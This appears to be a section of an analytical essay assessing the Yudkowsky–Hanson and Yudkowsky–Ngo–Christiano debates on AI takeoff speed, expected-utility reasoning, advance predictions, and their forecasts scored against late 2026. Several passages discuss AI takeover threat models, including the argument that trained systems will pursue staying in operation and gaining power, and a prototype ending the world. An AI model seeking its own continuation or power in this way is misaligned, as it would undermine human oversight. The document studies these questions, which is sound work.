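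Most of these rows describe things that outsiders can observe years ahead, so the table offers a weak test of Yudkowsky's view. It is weak because he adds that large enough returns on self-improvement would produce a single winner regardless of the other rows, and this was his main reason for expecting one. An industry that matched the right-hand column would therefore shift his view only a little, though he says that the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had already made him take the second case more seriously.

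### A plan to test the curves against history

Hanson wanted new abstractions about the distant future to be tested on familiar cases first, because he thought they were far too easy to invent. His own abstractions came from the economics of growth, where researchers had tried them out for decades. His objection was an early form of the charge that fast takeoff makes no predictions anyone can check.

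Yudkowsky replied with a lesson from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but it shifted when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. A trend in chip speeds or world output might break in the same way once the researchers were no longer human. He wanted models of the underlying causes, and proposed building them in three steps:

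1. Write each position as a set of curves relating investment in intelligence to its results, and state which curves its supporters think history has ruled out.
2. Put the rival positions into a common model, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which historical facts cause trouble for them.
3. Give simpler curves a higher prior, update on the historical record by Bayes' rule, and read off the probability of an explosion.

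The curves had to match a history that included hominid brains, chess programs, chip manufacture and economic growth. A curve would fail if it implied that ten chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Yudkowsky expected the third step to answer only a few yes-or-no questions, and thought the whole plan would require a doctoral thesis or a funded team. *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (MIRI, 2013) called the subject an open problem in MIRI's research programme, and Yudkowsky hoped that economists would take it up.

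Nobody appears to have completed the plan. In 2021 Yudkowsky still cited his own informal analysis from 2013 as the standard that the argument with Christiano failed to meet. Later modellers have estimated returns on AI research from data, which is similar to the plan's first step, but they did not try to put both sides of the 2008 debate into one model.

Even a completed version would have been a limited test. Both sides already knew the historical facts, so matching them would have been retrodiction. The test could have shown that some curves fit badly, but two models can make the same predictions about everything before AI improves AI and different predictions about what follows. Yudkowsky also admitted in a footnote that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out an explosion, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard.

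In the paper, Yudkowsky answered one version of the charge in advance. A superintelligence might exploit possibilities nobody has thought of, and he accepted that an argument resting on this would be impossible to defeat and therefore "insensitive to reality". He gloomily predicted that critics would say this of his whole thesis, and insisted that he meant the rest of the case to stand without it.

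### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3

The next decade brought evidence that neither man had described. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it a year later after learning only from games against itself. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, trained to predict text, turned out to handle a wide range of written tasks.

Yudkowsky counted much of this in his favour. In 2021 he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, and deep learning generally had changed his views a lot. He thought they showed that Hanson's reasons for thinking AI would not scale quickly had failed. Astral Codex Ten lists AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden jump, and agrees that it was one compared with earlier Go programs.

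The Go programs count against Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights, since a compact method overtook decades of accumulated work. They are much weaker evidence for recursive self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero improved its play, but it never changed the learning method that DeepMind's engineers had designed. Yudkowsky himself distinguished in 2008 between improvement by a fixed process and improvement of the process itself, and AlphaGo Zero did only the first.

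Yudkowsky was more reserved about GPT-3. He called its generality "weirdly shallow" because it covered a wider range of written problems than a chimpanzee could but was less deeply intelligent. He doubted that it showed AI would spend a long time being almost human and moderately useful. This resembles his 2013 footnote about matching *Homo erectus* by a method that does not generalise. His description may well have been right, but it also meant that a broadly capable system built without self-improvement did little to change his expectation of a later jump.

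Hanson's forecasts have a mixed record. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations of scanned human brains. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2022 that his position had become less relevant because machine learning had advanced so much faster than brain scanning. He also pictured many tools improving one another, but GPT-3 gained its range from one general training method. His forecasts about competition have done better. Several firms followed GPT-3 with similar language models, so designs converged and knowledge spread, even though some firms became more secretive. This favours the right-hand column of the table so far, but it can't show who would lead after a threshold that nobody has crossed.

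### A correct argument about the wrong subject

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky said he had mistakenly concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson. He had overlooked a duller route to rapid progress, training general methods with far more computing power. He described his case as "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter", because he thought that what he had said about self-improvement still held but that other things had happened first.

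Ngo, who was pressing Yudkowsky for advance predictions in the same exchange, thought the distinction was mostly semantic. He argued that a forecast needs the extra premise that nothing else will overtake the argument, and that if this premise is false, the argument for the forecast is incorrect. Yudkowsky answered "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud.

An example with made-up numbers shows what each of them was defending. Suppose someone in 2008 gave a probability of 0.9 to the claim that an AI able to do AI research would improve explosively, and 0.9 to the premise that nothing else would change the picture first. If the two are independent, the forecast that needs both gets 0.81. Suppose the arrival of deep learning then lowers the probability of the second premise to 0.5. The claim about self-improvement is still at 0.9, as Yudkowsky says, but the forecast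 has dropped to 0.45. Ngo likewise argued that anyone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding AGI.

The older texts partly support Yudkowsky's account. *Hard Takeoff* placed the main explosion at the point where an AI can do AI theory, and no system had reached that point by 2021. The 2013 paper also mentions that someone might start a takeoff by applying unprecedented computing power to methods that "don't entirely fail to scale". But Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he had always presented self-improvement as a way for AGI to go much further, never as the way AI would reach human-level generality. The 2013 paper fits that claim less well, because it treats an explosion starting from an AI less intelligent than human computer scientists as a serious possibility and raises the question of whether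 self-improvement might carry AI up to the human level.

Its main scenario also puts events in the wrong order, on a smaller scale. The AI solves protein structure prediction only after a run of self-improvement has used up the easy gains. DeepMind's AlphaFold, another of Yudkowsky's favourite examples of a sudden jump, learned to predict protein structures accurately without redesigning itself.

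The "wrong subject" account is fair as a correction to the argument. Yudkowsky admitted a specific error, explained how he had made it, and accepted Ngo's missing premise. But if he uses the account to stay as confident in the original forecast as he was before, he is rescuing the forecast. The claim that a mind would either get stuck or break through applied to one improving "without outside help", whereas AI has had the help of thousands of researchers with rapidly growing budgets. They may push it through the region around the threshold at their own pace, as the commenter suggested in 2008, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Yudkowsky's argument does not exclude this, but it gave his readers little reason to expect it.

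## Ngo's demand for advance predictions in 2021

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky based much of his pessimism on another general idea, that any mind able to solve hard, unfamiliar problems will plan roughly like a maximiser of expected utility. Ngo went back over the 2008 argument because he thought recursive self-improvement had turned out to be less informative about the course of AI than Yudkowsky expected, and that the same might happen with this idea. He wanted to know what the idea about planning had ever predicted successfully.

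### Expected utility

An agent that maximises expected utility gives each outcome a number, its utility, that reflects how much the agent wants it. For each possible action, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose someone sending a parcel values delivery on time at 10, late delivery at 4 and a lost parcel at 0. A fast courier delivers on time in 80 per cent of cases and loses the parcel in the other 20 per cent, which scores 8. The sender picks it over a slow courier that never loses a parcel but is late half the time, which scores 7.

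The theory doesn't require anyone to do the sum consciously. The usual argument for it is that people whose choices don't fit it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone will pay a penny to swap a cherry for a banana, another to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. After all three swaps, they have the fruit they started with and three pennies less. Yudkowsky thought the way to absorb the idea was to work through a few dozen such cases.

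In Shah and Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised how the idea applies to AI, though Yudkowsky disputed some of the wording. In his summary, making a plan that changes the world requires forecasting events, foreseeing obstacles and finding ways around them. Developers keep selecting AI systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that reason this way. This selection doesn't determine which goals the systems will pursue, but staying in operation and gaining power would help with most goals.

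### Yudkowsky's replies

Ngo first asked whether successful predictions in economics counted as evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky preferred the Apollo programme as evidence. Natural selection had shaped human brains for life on the savanna, yet people had used them to reach the moon, which suggested to him that planning towards outcomes is a simple pattern that carries over to new tasks. Ngo repeated that he was asking about predictions. He said it would be strange if a theory had such strong implications for things nobody can check yet but none for things people can check now.

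Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions tend to sound like common sense because people had already reached them by shallower routes. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy activities connected with reproduction, such as orgasms. A sceptic in his example objects that everybody knew that already. Yudkowsky argued that organisms might just as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills, and that only the evolutionary theory explains why they don't. Similarly, he said, expected utility predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that someone who loses an income to a new regulation will look for a way around it.

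The comparison is good, but it also shows why the utility examples are weak evidence. Pleasure in sex is strong evidence for evolutionary psychology, however long people have known about it, because it would be very unlikely under a theory that left human desires to chance. But almost every account of the mind implies that people want some things more than others, so the Bayes factor for that observation is close to 1. It would be the same if someone had predicted the observation a century in advance.

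Ngo objected that any theory can claim familiar facts as its predictions. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that only someone who derives predictions incorrectly can make just any theory predict those facts. Ngo replied that they were disputing whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions correctly. People have often believed elegant theories that seemed to match everything known so far, and Ngo regarded testable predictions as almost the only reliable protection against this mistake.

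Yudkowsky also pointed out that there is little to test the theory against. Only two processes have produced general problem-solving, natural selection and human thought, and everyone has already seen the results of both. A forecaster can reason carefully about those two cases, or can profess humility while relying on some unstated theory. Ngo thought that having so few cases made it a more serious omission that the theory had predicted nothing about them. Ngo had the stronger argument, because two data points are easy to fit, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points on a graph.

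Yudkowsky then cited political forecasters, who make well-calibrated predictions about murky questions, often without a theory that has predicted anything. But we know they are well calibrated only because people have scored their earlier forecasts. Ngo was asking for a record of advance predictions, which these forecasters have, so they are an odd example to use against him.

Yudkowsky's last reply was that he claimed less confidence than Ngo supposed. If this were thermodynamics, he would say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Without that sort of support, he said "it sure looks like X" and stayed alert for surprises, like someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north but doesn't walk as if holding a map. That is reasonable, but earlier in the conversation Ngo had asked how likely it was that humanity would be saved by a miracle, Yudkowsky's term for an unexpected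 favourable development, and Yudkowsky had put the chance below 10 per cent. He attributed much of that low figure to humanity being too unprepared to use a miracle if one came. Even so, he can't have given much probability to his theory being wrong.

Yudkowsky had one fair complaint. He wondered whether Ngo had asked what detailed predictions Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds had made. Christiano spends much of that essay explaining why his view need not fit the rate of progress in human evolution.

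### Bacteria and heat engines

Yudkowsky had offered one real advance prediction during the conversation, which was that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on possible futures, and will roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who joined the public discussion of the transcript, offered a prediction that biologists could test, and said he hadn't seen any data on it.

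Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back again. If the conversion uses energy, running both directions at once wastes it, so Wentworth expected the cell to suppress one of them. More generally, he predicted that at any moment someone could assign a value to every substance in the cell's metabolism, including its energy carrier, ATP, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

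The prediction rules out some combinations of reactions. Suppose that turning A into B uses up one unit of ATP, and that turning B back into A recovers none. A cell that runs the first reaction must value B at least as much as A and the ATP together, and a cell that runs the reverse reaction must value A at least as much as B. A cell that runs both must therefore value ATP at zero or less, which makes no sense for a cell short of energy. The same reasoning rules out less obvious combinations across many reactions. Wentworth added that, for *expected* utility, the value of a stored resource such as fat should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might face, with the same weights for every resource.

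Wentworth added that if the prediction failed, biologists would probably have found a cell using resources for something useful that nobody had understood. Another participant, Adam Shimi, complained that this sounded like a promise to keep the theory whatever happened. Wentworth replied that the fallback was also a prediction, and that it would be a very big strike against the theory if biologists examined the anomaly and found nothing new.

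A third participant defended the same habit with an example from physics. No heat engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work than the Carnot limit, 1 − T_c/T_h, where T_c and T_h are the absolute temperatures of its cold and hot sides. Between 300 and 600 kelvin, the limit is 50 per cent. If an inventor demonstrates an engine that seems to reach 60 per cent, a physicist will suspect a hidden energy source before doubting thermodynamics. Enough such engines, or a new theory that explained both these engines and all earlier ones, could still change the physicist's mind.

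The physicist's suspicion is respectable because other people can check it. If the engine gives 60 joules of work for 100 joules of heat, either at least 10 joules are coming from somewhere else, perhaps a battery that is running down, or the hot side is hotter than the inventor thinks and a thermometer should read at least 750 kelvin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports that Popper called an assumption added to save a theory ad hoc only when nobody could test it independently. It gives phlogiston, a material that chemists once believed burning substances release, as a notorious example of a theory defended badly. When some substances turned out to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight.

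Wentworth's fallback is much more like the hidden battery than like negative weight. But physicists trust the Carnot limit because many engines have stayed within it, and expected utility has no comparable record as a theory of minds. It is also harder to find an equivalent of the thermometer for a mind. Ngo brought up people who don't think in terms of outcomes at all, such as those with an instinct against killing. Yudkowsky called this a defect in humans' understanding of their own planning, "not a departure from consequentialist structure". He may be right, but the same answer could be given for almost any behaviour unless someone can establish what an agent values without first watching what it does.

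### When known facts count as much as predictions

Philosophers call building a theory to fit known facts accommodation. Predictivism is the view that such facts support a theory less than successful predictions do. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among its supporters. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason for believing it, and that this reason provides the extra support.

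The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Maher in favour of prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no obvious pattern, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory about the 100 tosses, but most people would bet on heads only in the second case. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is about one in 600 billion billion billion. Even if we had thought there was only a one in a million chance that the second person could foresee tosses, we should now be almost certain of it.

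The philosopher Marc Lange pointed out that the advantage disappears if the 99 tosses alternate between heads and tails. Anyone can then see the pattern, so it no longer matters who saw it first. In Maher's case, the predictions were informative because they showed that the predictor had a reliable method we couldn't inspect. In a similar example from Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism*, a stranger makes a long and precise list of predictions about your future and all of them come true, which would be some evidence even for clairvoyance.

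Facts used to build a theory can also support it as strongly as any evidence could. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, gives the example of a teacher who averages a class's test scores. The teacher's claim about the average is built entirely from those scores, yet they could hardly support it better, because a false claim about the average would not have fitted them.

An observation supports a theory less if it was used to set the theory's adjustable parts. John Worrall, another philosopher, compares two explanations of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. If the earth is itself a planet circling the sun, this happens whenever one planet overtakes another, with no further assumption. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre could reproduce the motion only by adding extra circles and adjusting them to fit. Astronomers had known about the backward motion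 for centuries before the sun-centred theory, but it supported that theory much more because the earth-centred astronomers had used their observations of it to set the circles.

Expected utility theory has an adjustable part of this sort, the utilities. If a woman turns down money, an observer can say that she valued her honour more, but this only sets a utility to fit her choice. The theory can be tested only once the utilities are set. If someone chooses apples over bananas and bananas over cherries, they should also choose apples over cherries, and that choice tests the theory equally well whether it was made last year or will be made tomorrow. Yudkowsky was therefore right that old facts can count in full, but his own examples mostly did little to test the theory.

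In the discussion afterwards Ngo put his worry in similar terms, writing that most attempts at a grand unifying theory are too vague to be wrong. He compared them to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows. A theory of AGI as the next stage of capitalism, for example, could fit nearly any outcome. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was judging a piece of mathematics as if it were a theory of gravity. Nobody expects calculus to lead astronomers to a new planet, as Newton's theory led them to Neptune. He thought Ngo should ask whether real minds come close to the mathematical ideal. Ngo accepted that calculus needs no such proof when its application is clear, as it is for the planets, but he didn't think "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for planning by outcomes, was clear enough yet outside a few artificial settings.

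Ngo also said he was asking what *outside observers* should believe when they have no time to acquire Yudkowsky's intuitions, not telling Yudkowsky to distrust them. Such observers are in much the same position as someone watching Maher's coin tosses. The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that when you can't examine a theory and count its adjustable parts, a successful prediction is good evidence that its builder did not tailor it too closely to the data. When you can, you don't need to ask how the builder arrived at it. Yudkowsky had told Ngo that grasping his concept of utility would take homework he didn't know how to set, so he could hardly expect readers to do without some other sign that his method worked.

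### From expected utility to a sudden takeoff

Even if Yudkowsky had won this argument outright, he would have shown very little about how fast AI will improve. Shah declared "violent agreement" that plans with a large impact require reasoning about consequences, and agreed that people will build AI that does this. But he expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to such planning, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Evidence that powerful AI will maximise expected utility therefore barely changes the odds between slow and fast takeoff. Similarly, Wentworth's bacteria could have a perfectly consistent metabolism without being about to take over the world.

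The case for a sudden takeoff also depends on AI passing quickly from shallow pattern-matching to dangerous planning. Soares, who was moderating in September, suggested on Yudkowsky's behalf that Yudkowsky's theory confidently ruled out a long "half-capable" period in between. Yudkowsky answered that such a period was "allowed", and that he would have no right to complain if it happened. He had said a little earlier that his model mainly ruled out AI reaching certain levels and staying there for ten years while companies perfected it and spread it widely enough to change the growth of world output. He thought AGI might well kill everyone before self-driving cars reached the market. In November he added that his answers had understated his confidence. He would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could raise output dramatically and people were really using it to do so, though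 no single principle ruled this out.

So the theory of takeoff did forbid something, or at least made it unlikely. But that prediction came mostly from Yudkowsky's views on regulation and on the gap between shallow and deep thinking, and very little from expected utility.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any advance predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky replied, "Not especially that come to mind", and added that on his model he shouldn't expect to know this, apart from rare flashes of predictability. Ngo had also asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky conceded that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei appeared to have made something like an advance prediction of it. Amodei's view seemed to him close to Christiano's.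 In September, Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions, and Yudkowsky was now applying that standard against himself. But he didn't think the evidence was strong enough to show that a much larger GPT would match a human.

Ngo then argued that even people of low intelligence have the general reasoning ability that Yudkowsky said chimpanzees lack. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of narrow AI in science fell in the small gap between such people and Einstein, so he expected narrow AI to do better science than people of low intelligence could. Yudkowsky suspected that the limit was below their level. Ngo called this a strong prediction and proposed testing it by giving someone at the tenth percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month, then comparing that person's answers with GPT-3's.

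Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and that fluent answers had almost nothing to do with science. He said a future GPT could hold its own against an economics professor by reusing arguments from the internet and still be unable to discover anything. He wouldn't trust published papers as a test either, and recalled that three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had fooled scientific journals with computer-generated nonsense. Ngo thought this position was not unreasonable, but said it made tests on which their predictions differed harder to find.

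Yudkowsky did name some results that would surprise him. He was "pretty sure" that GPT-4 would not produce correct and reasonable science papers, and he mostly expected the same of GPT-5 if it was just a larger GPT-3 with more training. He couldn't absolutely rule out that people would find some way to get such papers out of shallow systems within five years. But if a system did work as hard as inventing nanotechnology, he would suspect that training had made it too deep to be safe. That diagnosis might be correct, as the hidden battery might be for the engine, but checking it would require a way to measure depth of thought that doesn't rely on what the system has achieved.

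Ngo himself predicted in advance that AI could do mathematics shallowly, as it had played Go. Yudkowsky also expected this, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go, so a success would not have favored either man's view. AI systems can now do research mathematics, as Ngo's prediction implied. It is still hard to settle whether they do it shallowly, because neither man had said how to tell.

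## The Christiano–Yudkowsky search for a bet, 2021 to 2025

Later the same day, Christiano responded to the demand for predictions by offering to bet on his own. He said that Yudkowsky's views, as far as they had implied anything about 2015 to 2020, had been more wrong than right, and that he expected the same for 2025. He complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand". For two hours that night, and again in the comments after the transcript came out in November, they looked for something that one of them expected and the other didn't. They ended up with one bet, about a mathematics contest for school students.

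### Why no bet would fit

Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's. He expected its impact to double about once a year from then on, rather than every few weeks. He assumed that Yudkowsky expected AI to leap from far below human ability to far above it in many fields, and some products to jump from worthless to hugely valuable.

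Yudkowsky didn't expect that, at least not in income. He thought the economy no longer rewarded small amounts of cleverness, only enough to get around the bureaucracy. A digital currency 10 per cent better than the early e-gold would have been just as illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin. An AI might therefore be able to end the world without any earlier version having earned much. Christiano called this the main thing he had learned from the conversation. It weakened his best measure of where to expect big jumps, because he thought they were rare only where people were already trying hard, and income was the most general sign that they were. He attributed AlphaGo's leap to a large laboratory entering a field where a single programmer could set the record.

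Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't agree on a measure of AI progress either. They discussed tracking how much less computing power a fixed task requires as methods improve, or how much better the results become on a fixed budget. Yudkowsky thought the first would be "cool to measure" but saw no obvious link to anything important. Christiano then asked whether the curves relating a model's size to its errors would look unusual as AI reached what Yudkowsky called the core of generality. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might not make a big jump on existing tasks, but instead improve much faster on some task that few people cared about yet. He may be right, but his answer doesn't specify what an observer could watch for.

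Yudkowsky had the same complaint about Christiano, who expected some AI to make the whole field of AI research move twice as fast before takeoff. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if an AI helped to lay out a chip and researchers using the chip then wrote their papers in half the time, or if everything sped up except the journal editors. Christiano's answer was a clearer commitment than any Yudkowsky gave him. He said he meant the field's overall output, with whatever bottlenecks occurred in practice, so he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept it from ever doubling.

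Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Yudkowsky thought he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else" against a specific forecast of its growth. Christiano wanted a one-sided bet, because he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex flopped, and only a big upward jump in its value would distinguish their views. But Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Each man also pointed out ways the test would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Programmers might adopt even a much better tool slowly, and competition might keep its makers' earnings far below its value.

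Another problem was when a bet would pay out. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the end of the world, but noted that Yudkowsky could not win such a bet "until doom". In the discussion under a later post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he suggested that Yudkowsky could win if, for example, output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before. He admitted that it was unsatisfying to settle a bet right before the end of the world on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

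Christiano did make one forecast that could be proved wrong, though nobody took the other side. He predicted that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, because he believed Nvidia was selling its processors at ten times their cost and expected competitors to erode that margin. He had already lost a version of this bet over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 per cent and Nvidia rose 70 per cent. Yudkowsky had no counterprediction. Christiano told him he was welcome to make one, but "no saying in retrospect that reality proved you right if you don't".

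Nvidia later became the most valuable company in the world. That counts against Christiano's confidence that competition soon erodes a technical lead, which is one of his reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky had remarked that Nvidia's lead didn't seem to fit Christiano's view. He deserves a little credit for noticing this, but no more than that, because he made no forecast.

### Straight lines until the end

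After the transcript appeared, Yudkowsky offered a general explanation for the failure, which was that until near the end both of them would tend to forecast by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available". Christiano agreed that this was possible, but repeated that in that case Yudkowsky could not claim credit if the next five years went as expected.

The explanation doesn't sit well with something else Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread. Where Christiano thought that trends would stay on course, he said, he himself would shrug and say that they might stay on course or break. Someone who shrugs gives breaks a higher probability than someone who extrapolates, and other people can score the difference. Christiano described how. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five surprising developments a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gives each 5 per cent. If the five are independent and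 none of them happens, the Bayes factor is

(0.95 / 0.80)⁵ ≈ 2.4 in Christiano's favour.

If exactly one happens, it is

(0.20 / 0.05) × (0.80 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 2.0 in Yudkowsky's favour.

Five questions would not settle much, but a few dozen could. Yudkowsky preferred that Christiano publish his own view of the next five years and take credit if it came true. Christiano objected that if two out of twenty surprising things happened, nobody could tell whether to pay more attention to Yudkowsky. He was right, because calculating a Bayes factor requires the probability that each side assigned to what happened.

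Other participants argued about which trends mattered. Matthew Barnett, later a co-author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, plotted language models' scores on a standard test of predicting text and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, answered that GPT-3 was important because it could pick up a new task from a few examples, not because of its score, and that nobody had predicted this ability from the curve beforehand. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and called the gradualist argument a shell game, saying that people point to a smooth line after an ability has jumped and then expect the next ability to arrive smoothly.

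Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast the jobs AI would do, how much people would pay for it, or its score on any existing benchmark. He invited Yudkowsky to propose something else if he thought none of these measured what mattered. Another participant believed in jumps and was willing to forecast them, predicting at least two cases in 2022, and at least a hundred by 2030, in which making a model a hundred times larger would bring a disproportionate gain in ability. A takeoff would then be an unusually large jump of a familiar kind, and a decade without such jumps would be strong evidence against this version of the threshold view.

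### What Yudkowsky did rule out

Yudkowsky said a fair amount about what he didn't expect to see, much of it when Christiano described the AI industry he expected before takeoff. Christiano guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to reach trillions, mostly from investors hoping for future profits, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said all this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

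The table compares Yudkowsky's main statements with the situation in late 2026, using round figures. He made the statement about self-driving cars to Ngo and the others to Christiano.

| Statement in 2021 | Context and hedges | Late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output won't double over four years before it first doubles in one | An AI consuming the solar system within days counts as the one-year doubling | Growth is about 3 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over four years | Stands, but too early to judge |
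| Trillions in AI investment and revenue are "pretty darn prohibited" | A reaction to Christiano's whole scenario, with no exact limit | Large technology companies invest several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly for AI; sales of AI services are well below a trillion | Close to failing on investment; stands on revenue |
| AGI may kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialised | A possibility, not a firm forecast | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities | Did not happen |
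| AI will do all AI research only after the end of the world | He didn't want to sound definite before he understood the phrase | AI does a growing share of the research, but not all of it | Cannot yet be judged |
| 10 per cent world growth caused by AI is not forbidden | It would sound much more like Christiano's view; a rebound from a pandemic wouldn't count | No such year | No point to Christiano yet |
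| By 2035, deep learning might be as widespread as computers were in 1995 or 2005 | "Could perhaps see" it | Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week | Too slow by roughly a decade |

The investment row has no exact threshold because Christiano spoke of trillions in yearly spending at one point and in cumulative spending at another. If data centres count, total spending since 2021 has probably passed a trillion dollars, but yearly spending has not. Yudkowsky thought a rapid rise in investment would come about mainly if AI, like Bitcoin mining, made huge profits that officials couldn't effectively prohibit. Investors have instead spent largely in the hope of future profits, as Christiano described. Christiano had said that a leap from $100 billion of research spending in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, but the actual rise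 took several years.

The row on self-driving cars counts less against Yudkowsky than it might seem, because he had said only that AGI might come first. He also told Christiano that ten years would be long enough for many countries to approve the cars. Astral Codex Ten reported a narrower version, in which the world might end before ordinary people could buy a car that drives itself. That version has not been settled, since most privately owned cars still need an attentive driver.

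Growth of 3 per cent is hardly evidence for either man, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the end and Christiano warned that 10 per cent growth might come too late to be of any help. The rows that have gone against Yudkowsky are about money and adoption. He based those expectations on his view of regulators and big companies, not on self-improvement, so their failure is almost no evidence against a threshold. It does weaken his explanation of why the world should look ordinary before the threshold. People adopted chatbots without asking a regulator, and if other uses of AI spread as easily, a four-year doubling becomes more likely.

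### A prototype off to one side

A little over an hour after calling the trillions prohibited, Yudkowsky added that there might be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and the system that ends the world could still be a weird prototype off to one side. He thought big advances often come from areas where too few people are investing to guarantee that someone else will try the same thing. The Wright brothers accounted for very little of the world's spending on travelling machines, and AlphaGo came from a team of about 15 people while other companies were investing billions in better software.

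This is an escape clause, since it allows the sudden ending to follow even if the prohibited spending occurs. Yudkowsky wrote it down years before the spending arrived, so he can't have invented it to explain a failure. But it makes the prohibition a weak test of the main theory. The trillions being spent would be evidence that he had misjudged investors and regulators, but very little evidence about whether a prototype could take over the world.

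Christiano's view also forbids, or nearly forbids, what the clause describes. Yudkowsky suggested to him that, on this view, nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on an outlying approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, and Christiano broadly agreed. He said it surprises him when a project produces something worth far more than it cost, as it would if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second protein-folding system, as a prototype of what he meant, but Christiano guessed that its value was fairly small.

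A defender of either view can redefine the boundary of the field after seeing the result. If a small group succeeds with a new method, a gradualist can say that a jump was likely because few people were working on that method. If a large company succeeds, a believer in prototypes can say that the crucial idea came from a neglected part of the company. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as the centre of the field.

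The next day Yudkowsky did not rule out that the path to AGI ran further along a well-travelled road. He could even imagine, "though a bit less so", that it lay squarely in the middle of the gold rush, and he thought everyone would still die in that case. This suggests he thought the middle somewhat less likely, so advances from there count slightly against him. There have been many since 2021, because the companies that spend the most on language models have also built most of the strongest ones. In a follow-up conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that whether some quite different and much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. He is right, and no spending figure can rule such an algorithm out, but where past advances came from is still evidence about where to expect the next one.

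### The Olympiad wager

The one disagreement Christiano and Yudkowsky could settle was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which some researchers had proposed as a grand challenge for the field. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day, and in most years they need about five full solutions for gold. Christiano first estimated that an AI win was significantly more than five years away, and gave it about a 1 per cent chance of happening by 2024. Yudkowsky said he "would not be surprised at all" by shocking headlines about theorem-proving in 2023 and a win in 2024.

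When someone mentioned that forecasters on Metaculus gave about an 8 per cent chance by 2025, Yudkowsky replied that his own estimate was at least 16 per cent. Christiano went back over past papers and found that four solved problems had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered, and that a machine could solve several kinds of problem almost mechanically. He raised his estimate to 8 per cent.

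Christiano set out the terms in February 2022. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could earn gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, under the grand challenge's time limits. A silver or bronze medal would not count. They dropped the challenge's requirement that the AI's makers publish it beforehand, which Yudkowsky had called a foolish obstacle. Christiano put the chance of a gold below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. They staked credibility, not money. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year, normally the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no estimate for that.

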